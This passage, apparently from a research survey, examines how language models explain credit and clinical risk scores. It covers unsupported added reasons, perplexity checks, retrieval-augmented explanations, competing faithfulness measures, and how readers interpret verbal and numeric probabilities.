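According to *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), counterfactual explanations are designed only to achieve acceptance, meaning a better prediction, while good advice should also improve the actual outcome. The paper proposes a method that uses knowledge of causes to choose actions that improve the outcome, and adjusts the later decision to reflect the improvement. Lenders also have a reason to care about this difference, because advice that encourages gaming makes the model's predictions less accurate, and the advice stops working once the lender retrains the model. An applicant who had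 closed her account would then have gained nothing. However, the lender needs to know what causes default, and an attribution cannot provide that knowledge.

### Why some prompts ask for reasons anyway

The main argument for adding reasons is that readers struggle with a bare ranking. Martens and colleagues asked 68 people to pick the best one-sentence summary of a credit assessment. 84% chose correctly when given a GPT-4 story, compared with 34% when given a SHAP plot. This doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the stories also replaced a technical chart with sentences. A fairer test would compare a text with reasons to one without.

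In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) draw on linguistics and social science to argue that a list of features shows people what influenced a prediction but leaves them to work out why it occurred. They want explanations to identify causes and effects. They measure this partly by counting 19 phrases such as "as a result" and "due to", so a false cause scores as well as a true one on this measure.

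Their own example of a good narrative contains few added reasons. It describes how the loan amount pushed the prediction toward bad credit risk, and how the applicant's age and rented home pulled it back. Those links concern only contributions to the score, so a text can be connected and readable without explaining why people default. The example does include one small invention, that the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount. SHAP values have sizes and signs but don't describe a sequence of steps.

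The simplest objection to added reasons is that readers cannot tell them apart from the rest of the letter. The loan applicant might respond to the sentence about changing circumstances by sending the bank proof that her job is secure. If job security has no bearing on how the risk model scores long loans, she has responded to a reason that came only from the language model. A sensible-sounding reason can also make an accidental pattern in the data look like sound lending practice and discourage her from questioning it.

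Five of the 36 data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed raised a similar objection, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". Lay readers rarely complained about this, but their satisfaction is weak evidence. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users found explanations with no real information as satisfying as ones they could act on.

### Checking reasons with perplexity

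SHAP values can't confirm or refute an added reason, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues looked for another way to check it. Their extractor takes only the text as input and condenses the reason given for each feature into one standalone sentence. For example, a text might include the claim that a football team's many fouls reduced its chances of an award because people dislike aggressive play. The extracted reason would be "Aggressive play is not appreciated in football."

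The researchers then calculated the sentence's perplexity, which measures how unexpected it is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $p_i$ is the probability the language model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If a sentence has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is $0.001^{-1/4}\approx 5.6$. Less likely tokens raise the perplexity. For the small model Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

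To test the idea, the researchers took 50 extracted reasons and rewrote them by hand to make them unreasonable. Three turned out to be statements of fact about the data, which left 47. Perplexity rose for 42 of these and fell slightly for the other five. The largest decrease was for a sentence about how a pupil's social life affects grades, an effect that could be argued either way.

The check failed on whole explanations. The perplexity of the language models' reasons should have risen when they wrote from the reversed attributions described earlier, because they had to explain claims such as low savings making a borrower safer. Instead, it fell in all four runs for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose in some runs and fell in others.

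Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think this is partly because the two tests produced different kinds of sentences. The researchers had made reasonable claims sound wrong, while a language model tends to make even an odd claim sound right. For example, it might write that people with small savings are careful about taking on debt, rather than that low savings make people reliable. The first wording is ordinary, so its perplexity is low. The language models also changed some of the reversed signs back, so they could give the usual reason for those features.

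Perplexity has other weaknesses as a check. Spelling mistakes and unusual wording raise it, and repetition lowers it. In Cedro and Martens's example, a monotonous list of SHAP values scored 4.65, while the more natural narrative scored 15.10. More importantly, low perplexity shows only that a sentence resembles what people write. "People without a checking account are riskier borrowers" would probably pass the check, although the model calculated the opposite for this applicant.

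### How often texts contain unsupported claims

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did not count how many of the extracted reasons were unsupported, so the closest figures come from related tasks. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' phone and activity data, such as a day with very little sleep. Three fairly small language models wrote the explanations, and an LLM judge answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one. Three of the questions were about whether the explanation named an unsupported cause, treated an association as a cause, or made up a mechanism.

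When the prompt only asked what might have caused the unusual day, the judge answered yes to 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset. The texts usually described the day correctly but then attributed it to something like stress or fatigue without evidence. Cautious wording didn't fix this, since "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if the data contain nothing about stress. Telling the language models to stay within the evidence reduced the overall score for unsupported claims by 37% to 42%. Adding more data did not reliably help. In one dataset, including students' calendars and deadlines left the score almost unchanged, perhaps because each detail could be used in another unsupported explanation. Giving a model a loan applicant's full profile could have the same effect.

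The nearest figures on advice come from medicine. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Doshi (2026) gave 200 invented patient questions to three versions of FLAN-T5, an older language model much weaker than those now in use. Treatment instructions, such as to start or stop a medicine, appeared in 13.5% of the small version's answers, 2.5% of the medium version's and 31% of the large version's. A program found these instructions by searching for set phrases, so the figures include good advice as well as bad. Risky wording became much more common when the prompt invited suggestions about managing the condition. The prompts that ask what a refused applicant should do next also invite suggestions.

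*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 answers by an OpenAI language model with template answers to the same questions. The answers explained actual model predictions about loan decisions and diabetes risk. The language model's prompt included an instruction to use only the information supplied. The raters, 9 experts and 11 lay people, had to treat any additional information as incorrect, however plausible it was. The table shows the experts' average ratings for factual correctness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

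| Basis of the answer | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Written background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 |

Feustel and colleagues attribute SHAP's very low rating to a different kind of error, in which the language model occasionally misread the direction of the bars in a chart that the prompt described in words. Their result for counterfactual explanations is more relevant here because the language model had the correct counterfactual in its prompt but sometimes added assumptions or dropped a condition on which the changed decision depended. An applicant could then hear that a shorter loan would be enough when the calculation had also assumed a smaller loan amount.

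These ratings are rough, since there were only five answers of each type and the experts agreed on correctness hardly more than chance would produce. Lay raters saw no significant difference in correctness overall, and preferred the language model's answers even when those answers contained errors. The experts' ratings did not drop for answers based on background knowledge. For these answers, the prompt already contained a written argument, for example about glucose testing, so the language model could rephrase that argument and had less need to invent one.

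## Adding retrieved documents and statistics

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents or data and adds them to the prompt before the language model writes. This automatically supplies the kind of written material that the language model handled best in the study by Feustel and colleagues. Retrieval can reduce invented content and lets an explanation include facts that no attribution contains. But a retrieved passage can be true in general and still be unrelated to how the risk model reached a particular score.

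### What the software looks up

Someone first has to choose the documents, such as a bank's lending guide. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which an embedding model converts every passage into numbers in advance. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the most similar passages and copies them into the prompt. Statistics are simpler to add because a program can read the right row from a table.

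The table shows what each kind of material could add to the invented loan applicant's letter. The details of the lending guide and the past cases are invented too.

| Material | Sentence it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Statistics about other applicants | 95% of applicants ask for a shorter loan than yours |
| Documentation of the risk model | The model learned from loans made in the 1970s |
| Lending guide | Loans longer than 36 months need a second signature |
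| Similar past cases | Of 50 earlier borrowers with similar applications, 16 defaulted |

Mishra and colleagues distinguish systems that search once and then write from "agentic" ones, in which the language model decides when to search, what to search for and whether to search again. If the first search misses an important passage, a system that searches only once cannot go back for it.

### Returns to a psychiatric emergency department

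*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) predicts which psychiatric patients will return to an emergency department within 30 days. The data cover 42,464 visits to an academic medical center in the southern United States between 2018 and 2022. Patients returned after 26.6% of these visits. An XGBoost model calculates the risk score, and a language model explains it to clinicians.

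The prompt for each patient combines the SHAP values, the patient's own data, cohort statistics, and the score thresholds that separate low from high risk. The language model can then write that a patient's four visits in two months are well above the cohort average of 1.03, and that this contributed most to the higher risk. The SHAP values alone would support only the claim about contribution. Every prompt contains the same kinds of information, so the software can't pick an irrelevant document.

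Even a correct average can mislead. The number of recent visits ranged from 0 to 52, so a few very frequent visitors pull the average up. A patient with one visit would look typical compared with the average, but may well have had more visits than most other patients.

Two evaluators, a medical student and a graduate student in clinical informatics, independently checked 100 randomly selected explanations against the patient records, the cohort statistics and the SHAP values. They found one error, a figure of 92 that should have been 93. This is much better than most results for explanations of credit scores, but with only 100 texts the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. The published scores are also hard to interpret, because they are 99 out of 100 on each of four criteria, including logical coherence and agreement with SHAP, when a single wrong figure should have affected only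 factual accuracy. Another criterion was whether the explanation agreed with medical knowledge, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

Some of the features with the largest SHAP values were categories for missing information. For example, exercise habits were unclear in 60% of patients' records. Ahmed and colleagues warn that such a feature probably reflects gaps in the records, and that explanations should say so. A sentence such as "Your unclear exercise habits raised your risk" would match the attribution, but a patient could easily take it as advice to exercise more. The researchers did not test the explanations on patients or measure their effect on clinicians' trust and decisions.

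### A language model that consults risk calculators

Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, gave the language model more control. GPT-4 or GPT-4o receives a description of each available tool and decides which one to use. It reads the result, uses another tool if necessary, and then answers the clinician's question. The researchers built three versions:

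| Risk score | What it estimates | What the language model can also consult |
|---|---|---|
| QRisk3 | Risk of cardiovascular disease within 10 years | The paper that introduced QRisk3 and a UK clinical guideline |
| A machine-learning model built with AutoPrognosis | Risk of cardiovascular disease | SHAP values and a document about the model's features, method and training data |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Yearly risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | The paper that introduced the score and a UK clinical guideline |

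In one example, the AutoPrognosis version puts a patient's risk at 4.2%. It attributes this mainly to her age and family history, and lists being a woman, not smoking and having low lipoprotein(a), a blood fat, as factors that reduced the risk. With QRisk3, a clinician can also ask what the risk would be if the patient's blood pressure were normal, and the language model reruns the calculator with the new value. A bank would likewise need to rerun its model with a shorter loan term before recommending one.

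The version with QRisk3 correctly answered 126 of 127 questions, and the one for stroke risk correctly answered 104 of 106. GPT-4 without tools correctly answered 56 of the 127. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because 30 of the questions were about a specific patient's risk, the reasons for it or the effect of a change, and GPT-4 could not calculate these. On the other 97 questions, GPT-4 answered 56 correctly and the QRisk3 version answered 96.

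GPT-4's remaining errors show why documentation is useful. When the researchers asked for the 21 features in QRisk3, GPT-4 omitted at least one every time, and in nine of ten answers it added features that QRisk3 does not use, such as asthma. It also gave an outdated age range for risk scoring, because the guideline changed after GPT-4's training ended.

Clinicians can press a "source" button to see which tool the language model used and with what input. This is more reliable than asking the language model. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compares language models' accounts of which document mattered most with the effect of removing each document, and concludes that these accounts are unreliable. But the button shows only that the language model consulted a guideline, so someone still has to check whether the answer matches it.

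The test questions were clear and well formed, and no clinicians tried the system in practice. Imrie and colleagues suggest that patients could use such a system too, but they did not test this.

### When a true passage gives a false reason

Suppose the bank's lending guide warns that applicants without a checking account are a higher risk, because the bank cannot see their income. The software finds this passage for the loan applicant, and her letter reads:

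> You have no checking account. As our lending guide explains, this makes an applicant a higher risk, because we cannot see your income.

The letter describes the guide accurately, but the missing account lowered her risk in the bank's model. An applicant who looked up the guide would find the passage and probably take it as proof that the letter was right.

The prompt for *NEURON* (2026), which explains the predicted risk of death for intensive-care patients, has separate labelled blocks for the model's main features, the patient's data and general clinical knowledge. But it also forbids any mention of SHAP or the model's internal mechanics, so a reader of the explanation may be unable to tell which statements came from the model and which from a guideline.

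*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) pairs a random forest's prediction of whether a patient has diabetes with reasons from a language model. The language model reads the patient's data and passages from a medical reference work, then makes its own prediction and gives reasons for it, without seeing the random forest's prediction or attribution. If the two predictions match, as they did for 82% of the test patients, the clinician sees the language model's reasons.

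Two systems can reach the same prediction for different reasons, so this match does not show that the language model has explained the random forest. Both were also wrong for about 18% of patients, since the random forest was right for 75%, the language model was right for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. More than a fifth of the reasons shown to clinicians would therefore support a wrong prediction. In the example that Mannocci and colleagues print, the reasons broadly match the random forest's attribution. But the language model's output also includes the statement that the retrieved documents "do not give specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes", and it lists an entry titled "Mean" among the relevant documents.

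A retrieved passage can be about the right risk score and still be irrelevant to the prediction. QRisk3's developers considered HIV or AIDS status as an input but left it out. A passage about that choice could lead a language model to present HIV as a reason for a patient's score.

Statistics can come from the wrong population or year. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) combined a credit model trained on LendingClub loans with a search of lending policy. In the loan data, 23% of 2017 loans defaulted, compared with 16% of 2018 loans. An applicant with a 20% risk would therefore be safer than the 2017 average but riskier than the 2018 average. Likewise, an "average" risk in the psychiatric study means average among people who had already needed emergency care, not among the general public.

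Sometimes the search does not find the necessary fact. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested small open models on general-knowledge questions. In the two worst combinations of model and question set, 71 and 93 of 100 answers were unsupported when the software retrieved only one passage. With two to four passages, between 26 and 48 were unsupported. When the fact was missing, the models often gave a plausible answer from their own knowledge. Perplexity would not have flagged these answers, because in both combinations the unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than the supported ones.

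Adding a citation does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT 61 patient questions in December 2024 and again, with a newer model, in August 2026, requesting references after each answer. The share of high-quality sources rose from 77% to 97%, but the share that fully supported the claim rose only from 80% to 86%. Most of the remaining sources in 2026 supported part of the claim or only the general topic. Ekenci and Altan could not confirm whether ChatGPT had searched for documents or produced the references from memory.

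### Two tests called faithfulness

Developers of retrieval systems also use the word "faithfulness", but for a different test. In RAGAS, a common set of measures for these systems, faithfulness is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains:

$$\text{faithfulness to the retrieved text}=\frac{\text{claims that the text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

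For Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, a faithful attribution is one that reports what the model actually does. The loan example shows how far apart the two tests can be. Suppose the lending guide contains the warning about checking accounts and the rule about second signatures:

| Sentence in the letter | Compared with the guide | Compared with the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Having no checking account made you a higher risk | Supported | Wrong direction |
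| Loans longer than 36 months need a second signature | Supported | Not about the score |
| The length of your loan raised your predicted risk by nine percentage points | Not mentioned | Correct |
| Having no checking account lowered your predicted risk by four percentage points | Contradicted | Correct |

A letter with only the first two sentences scores 2/2 for faithfulness to the guide, although it gives the applicant a false reason. A letter with only the last three scores 1/3, although all of it is true. Adding the attribution to the retrieved text raises the accurate letter's score to 3/3, but the misleading letter still scores 2/2 because the guide still supports its false sentence. Its score would drop only if the judge noticed that the guide and the attribution disagreed and gave priority to the attribution.

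The other main RAGAS measures do not help with this because none of them involves the risk model. According to *ragR* (2026), they measure whether the useful passages rank near the top, whether the passages contain enough information, and whether the answer addresses the question.

Tiwari's evaluation of the policy search has a similar limit. The best search method ranked the right section of the lending policy first for 26 of 28 test questions, and every method placed it in the top five. But the test had only nine sections, so five chosen at random would include the right one more than half the time. More importantly, finding the right section does not show that an explanation represents it correctly or that the section affected the applicant's score.

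A system can also be designed to pass only the first test. In *SHIELD*, a classifier reads radiology reports and predicts which patients need a referral for a possible bone tumor. A language model then looks in the report for phrases that justify the prediction. The developers state that these phrases are not meant to explain how the classifier works. If the classifier had relied on something irrelevant, such as one hospital's standard wording, the language model could still find a convincing phrase.

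### How often retrieval systems make unsupported claims

The most detailed recent figures come from law. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code. The systems combined four language models with two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) and E5 (which compares embeddings). The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim the evidence did not support.

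| Language model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 22% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 48% | 46% | 32% |

The search method made a large difference, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4 when both used E5. The rates per claim were much lower, between 1% and 18%. With BM25, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were unsupported. But its answers averaged about 18 claims, so one answer in five still contained an unsupported claim, and a long letter about a loan would carry the same risk.

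Questions worded like an ordinary citizen's generally led to more unsupported claims than those worded like a legal expert's. Questions based on a false assumption were also a particular problem, and a refused applicant might well ask one, such as "Will I get the loan if I open a checking account, since not having one counted against me?"

Rates of false or unsupported statements vary widely in other fields. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, a search-based assistant made false or incoherent statements in 11.5% of the cases in which readers used it. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) uses 1,350 answers from three small models released in 2023, and 684 of those answers contain unsupported content. Unsupported content was most common when the models turned structured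 data into text, which is the task closest to explaining a risk score. Current models would probably do better.

The choice of judge can change such figures considerably. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a repair method reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 28 percentage points with one language model as the judge, 21 with another and 1.5 with a third.

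None of these studies evaluated explanations of risk scores for lay readers. The psychiatric study had the most similar task, but its explanations were for clinicians. Han, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Aegis*, describe a prototype whose audience is the closest match. It asks members of the public about smoking, family history and symptoms, uses fixed rules rather than a black-box model to assign them a low, medium or high risk of lung cancer, and answers their questions using retrieved health information. Han and colleagues state that nobody has tested whether the system finds the right passages, represents them accurately or gives safe answers.

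## Putting probability and uncertainty into words

A letter can contain only correct figures and no invented claims, yet still mislead readers about how certain the result is. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant whose score is 0.34, "You are likely to default, mainly because of the length of your loan." This sentence hides doubts about whether she will default, whether 34% is the right figure for people like her, and whether the length of the loan mattered most.

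### What is uncertain about a score of 34%

If the score is calibrated, about 66 of every 100 applicants with this score will repay, so it is wrong to describe an applicant with this score as likely to default.

The figure of 34% may itself be wrong. Suppose the bank has records of only 50 earlier borrowers with similar applications, 16 of whom (32%) defaulted. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible default rates for such borrowers:

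$$0.32\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.68}{50}}=0.32\pm0.13$$

The range of 19% to 45% includes the bank's limit of 25%, so these records cannot show that borrowers like her default at a rate above the limit. With 500 similar borrowers and the same share of defaults, the range would run from 28% to 36%.

Scores can also be systematically too high or too low. To check this, a bank can group past loans by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of loans in that group that defaulted. The figures in this table are invented.

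| Score | Loans | Average score | Share that defaulted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 600 | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 300 | 34% | 45% | 11 points |
| Above 0.50 | 100 | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of loans in each group:

$$0.6\times0.01+0.3\times0.11+0.1\times0.02=0.041$$

The scores in the applicant's group are 11 percentage points too low, even though the average error is only four points. Her group is also the hardest to check. Once the bank refuses everyone with a score of 0.25 or higher, it no longer learns whether people with a score of 0.34 would have repaid, so it has to rely on older loans. The score may also be unreliable for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

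The explanation has its own uncertainty. Suppose another applicant's loan length contributed +0.081 to the score and his savings +0.079. The sentence "The length of your loan counted most" matches these values. But if the software estimates SHAP values from a sample, a second run could reverse the order and give him a different main reason.

| Ordinary sentence | What it leaves out | More accurate sentence |
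|---|---|---|
| You are likely to default | Most applicants with this score repay | Of 100 applicants with this score, about 34 default and 66 repay |
| Your risk of default is 34% | The bank has seen few similar loans | We estimate your risk at 34%, but we have few similar loans to compare, and the true figure could be well below or above this |
| The length of your loan counted most | Another feature was almost tied with it | The length of your loan and your savings counted about equally |

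Adding a cautious word does not solve the problem. "You may default" is true of almost every borrower. "We are not sure that you will repay" could refer to the 34% or to the bank's doubts about that figure.

### Different descriptions of the same risk

The applicant's risk is 34% and the average is 20%. The bank could describe the gap between them in at least three ways:

| Description | Calculation |
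|---|---|
| Your risk of default is 14 percentage points higher than average | 34 − 20 = 14 |
| Your risk of default is 70% higher than average | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |
| Your chance of repaying is about 18% lower than average | (80 − 66) ÷ 80 = 0.175 |

All three are correct, but "70% higher" sounds much worse than the other two, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that her risk is 70%. If the letter includes both 34% and 20%, she can see the size of the gap.

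Wording affects professionals' choices too. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* (2013) reports an experiment in which family doctors imagined being patients. Of those offered a medicine that would cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Only 18% accepted when the medicine was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, although the effect was the same. The second wording gave two absolute figures instead of a relative change and also referred to surviving instead of dying, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered.

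### How people read words such as "likely" and "rare"

Many organisations prefer words to numbers because they worry that readers will not understand a percentage. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand and rate such words in health information. The table shows the percentages people assigned to six of these words. A dash means the review gives no range of individual answers.

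| Word | Average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | – |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | – |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The most extreme answers may come from a few people who misunderstood the question, but even the averages differ widely between studies. None of the overall averages is close to the applicant's score of 34%. It falls between those for "unlikely" and "possible", so either word would give the average reader the wrong idea of her risk.

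Readers would have trouble noticing such a misunderstanding. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), several reviews found that each person uses these words fairly consistently, but people differ in what they mean by them. One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, and neither has a reason to suspect the bank meant something else. Other studies found that even one person's usage may be inconsistent, because the meaning of a word can change with the context.

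Official definitions vary too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) compares three scales on which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and 60–90% for NATO. Readers of IPCC reports often don't follow the IPCC's scale. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) notes that these readers tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, and sometimes reverse the intended order of the terms.

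*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment with sentences from climate reports in which people read "unlikely" as 44% on average and "likely" as 54%. The IPCC uses the two words for probabilities below 33% and above 66%. In Wintle and colleagues' own study, which used sentences from US intelligence reports, the averages were 29% and 73%. The topic may account for part of the difference, since people's beliefs about climate change influenced how they read the climate sentences. A refused applicant's personal stake in the result could similarly influence how she reads these words.

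The worst mismatch is on medicine leaflets. Under European guidelines, a "common" side effect affects 1% to 10% of users and a "rare" one 0.01% to 0.1%, but lay readers, on average, take the words to mean 59% and 10%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients who took statins, a type of cholesterol medicine. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Patients given the number still overestimated the rare risk, but by far less.

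Such misreadings could affect what people do. *Words or numbers?* (2014), a meta-analysis of trials on side-effect wording, found that descriptions in words had a larger effect than numbers on people's hypothetical decisions about whether to take a medicine.

### What numbers add

A bank could define its terms in a glossary, but readers may not look at it. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences containing phrases such as "very unlikely" and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. The official definitions appeared in brackets after the phrase, in a box that opened when the reader pointed at the phrase, in a table behind a link, or not at all. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one.

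| Where the definition appeared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| In a pop-up box | 40% |
| In brackets in the sentence | 66% |

Only about half of the people with the link or the pop-up box ever used it. Those who did came closer to the official ranges, but not as close as people who saw the numbers in the sentence.

Adding a number to a word helps, but the combination can be worse than the number alone. Yang and colleagues cite a trial in which 339 people estimated the risk of a cancer drug's side effects. Those given words and numbers made higher estimates for every side effect than those given only numbers, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. The two findings are compatible if readers settle on an estimate between the number and their own sense of the word. A word does most harm when its official meaning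 is far from its ordinary one, as it is when "common" means a risk of 1% to 10%, and as it would be in "likely (34%)".

Words alone may be especially unsuitable for describing personal risks. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020) reports an experiment in which people given only words estimated risks less accurately when the information was tailored to an individual than when it was generic. Adding numbers removed this difference. A risk score is always about one person, so a letter that describes it only in words may have the same problem.

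In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues compared, most people also said they preferred numbers, alone or combined with words. This preference is stronger among people who are better educated or more comfortable with numbers, so an average could hide the needs of others.

The number should still come with the group and period it describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for developers of patient decision aids, warns against sentences such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because they don't specify which people the 10% refers to. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" gives both the group and the period. A loan letter needs the same two facts. A reader who sees only "34% chance of default" cannot tell whether this covers one year or all 48 months of the loan, and could think she will miss 34%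 of her payments.

The format also affects how large a risk feels. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) compared four ways of writing the same number. People perceived the risk as lowest when it was written as a percentage. Perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher with "x in 100", 13 points higher with "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher with "1 in x". "About 1 in 3" might therefore sound worse to the applicant than 34%, although the study covered risks only up to 20%. Yang and colleagues report some evidence that readers understand frequencies more accurately than percentages, but conclude that no single format suits every purpose.

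The bank could combine these findings in two sentences:

> Of 100 applicants with an estimated risk like yours, we expect about 34 to default before the end of the loan and 66 to repay. Among all our applicants, we expect about 20 in 100 to default.

The figure of 66 is worth including. In a placebo trial that Yang and colleagues cite, 54.5% of participants who received standard information about side effects blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% when the information emphasised the positive side.

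### How language models translate words and numbers

A language model that expresses 34% as a word has to choose one that the reader will take to mean roughly 34%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested how well this might work. They asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, ten times per expression. They then compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

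The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher figures than people for the expressions in between, with the largest gap for "possible" (about 51% for the models and 37% for people). Part of this gap may come from which human estimates were used for comparison, since the average for "possible" was 43% in the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed.

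Petridis and colleagues point out that if a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than people do, someone who reads that default is unlikely could infer a lower risk than the model estimated. They also found weak evidence that the gap between models and people is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. Asking the models to explain their answers made each model more consistent but didn't bring its answers closer to people's.

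Another of their tests is closer to what happens in a loan letter. The researchers gave each model a probability from 0 to 100% and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate request, they asked the same model what number the phrase stands for. If a model described 34% as "unlikely" and then put "unlikely" at 20%, its error would be 14 points.

| Language model | Average error (points) |
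|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, did worse. The small models that a bank could run cheaply are the least reliable here, as they were with the direction of each feature's effect. Even a model with no error in this test could mislead the applicant, because the test only measures whether the model is consistent with itself.

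A model's beliefs can also distort its reading of these words. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Catarina Belem and colleagues, in which language models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they took to be true. People did this too, but much less. If a bank uses an LLM judge to check its letters, the judge might take "possible" to mean a higher risk when an applicant has no checking account.

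The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep the probability as a number. Language models copy it reliably. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, every text gave the predicted probability correctly, except for 9.5% of those Ministral 14B wrote about the Saudi employees.

### What readers infer from a confident explanation

A letter can give the right percentage and still sound too certain. The best evidence on how tone affects readers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), a study of language models that answered questions themselves. The 301 participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered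 trivia questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the language model's own confidence, which readers don't normally see. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer it chose. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

People generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were, and their estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' own confidence. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored 0.59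 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to trust, and most of it was missing from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest texts, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether it was right. AUC was 0.54 for the long texts and 0.57 for the shortest ones, a difference too small to matter.

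The wording strongly affected readers' trust, which was lowest when the text began with "I am not sure" and highest when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because these cases were selected from existing responses, the study does not show that readers who always receive matched wording would do equally well. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most participants did not know enough to correct the model.

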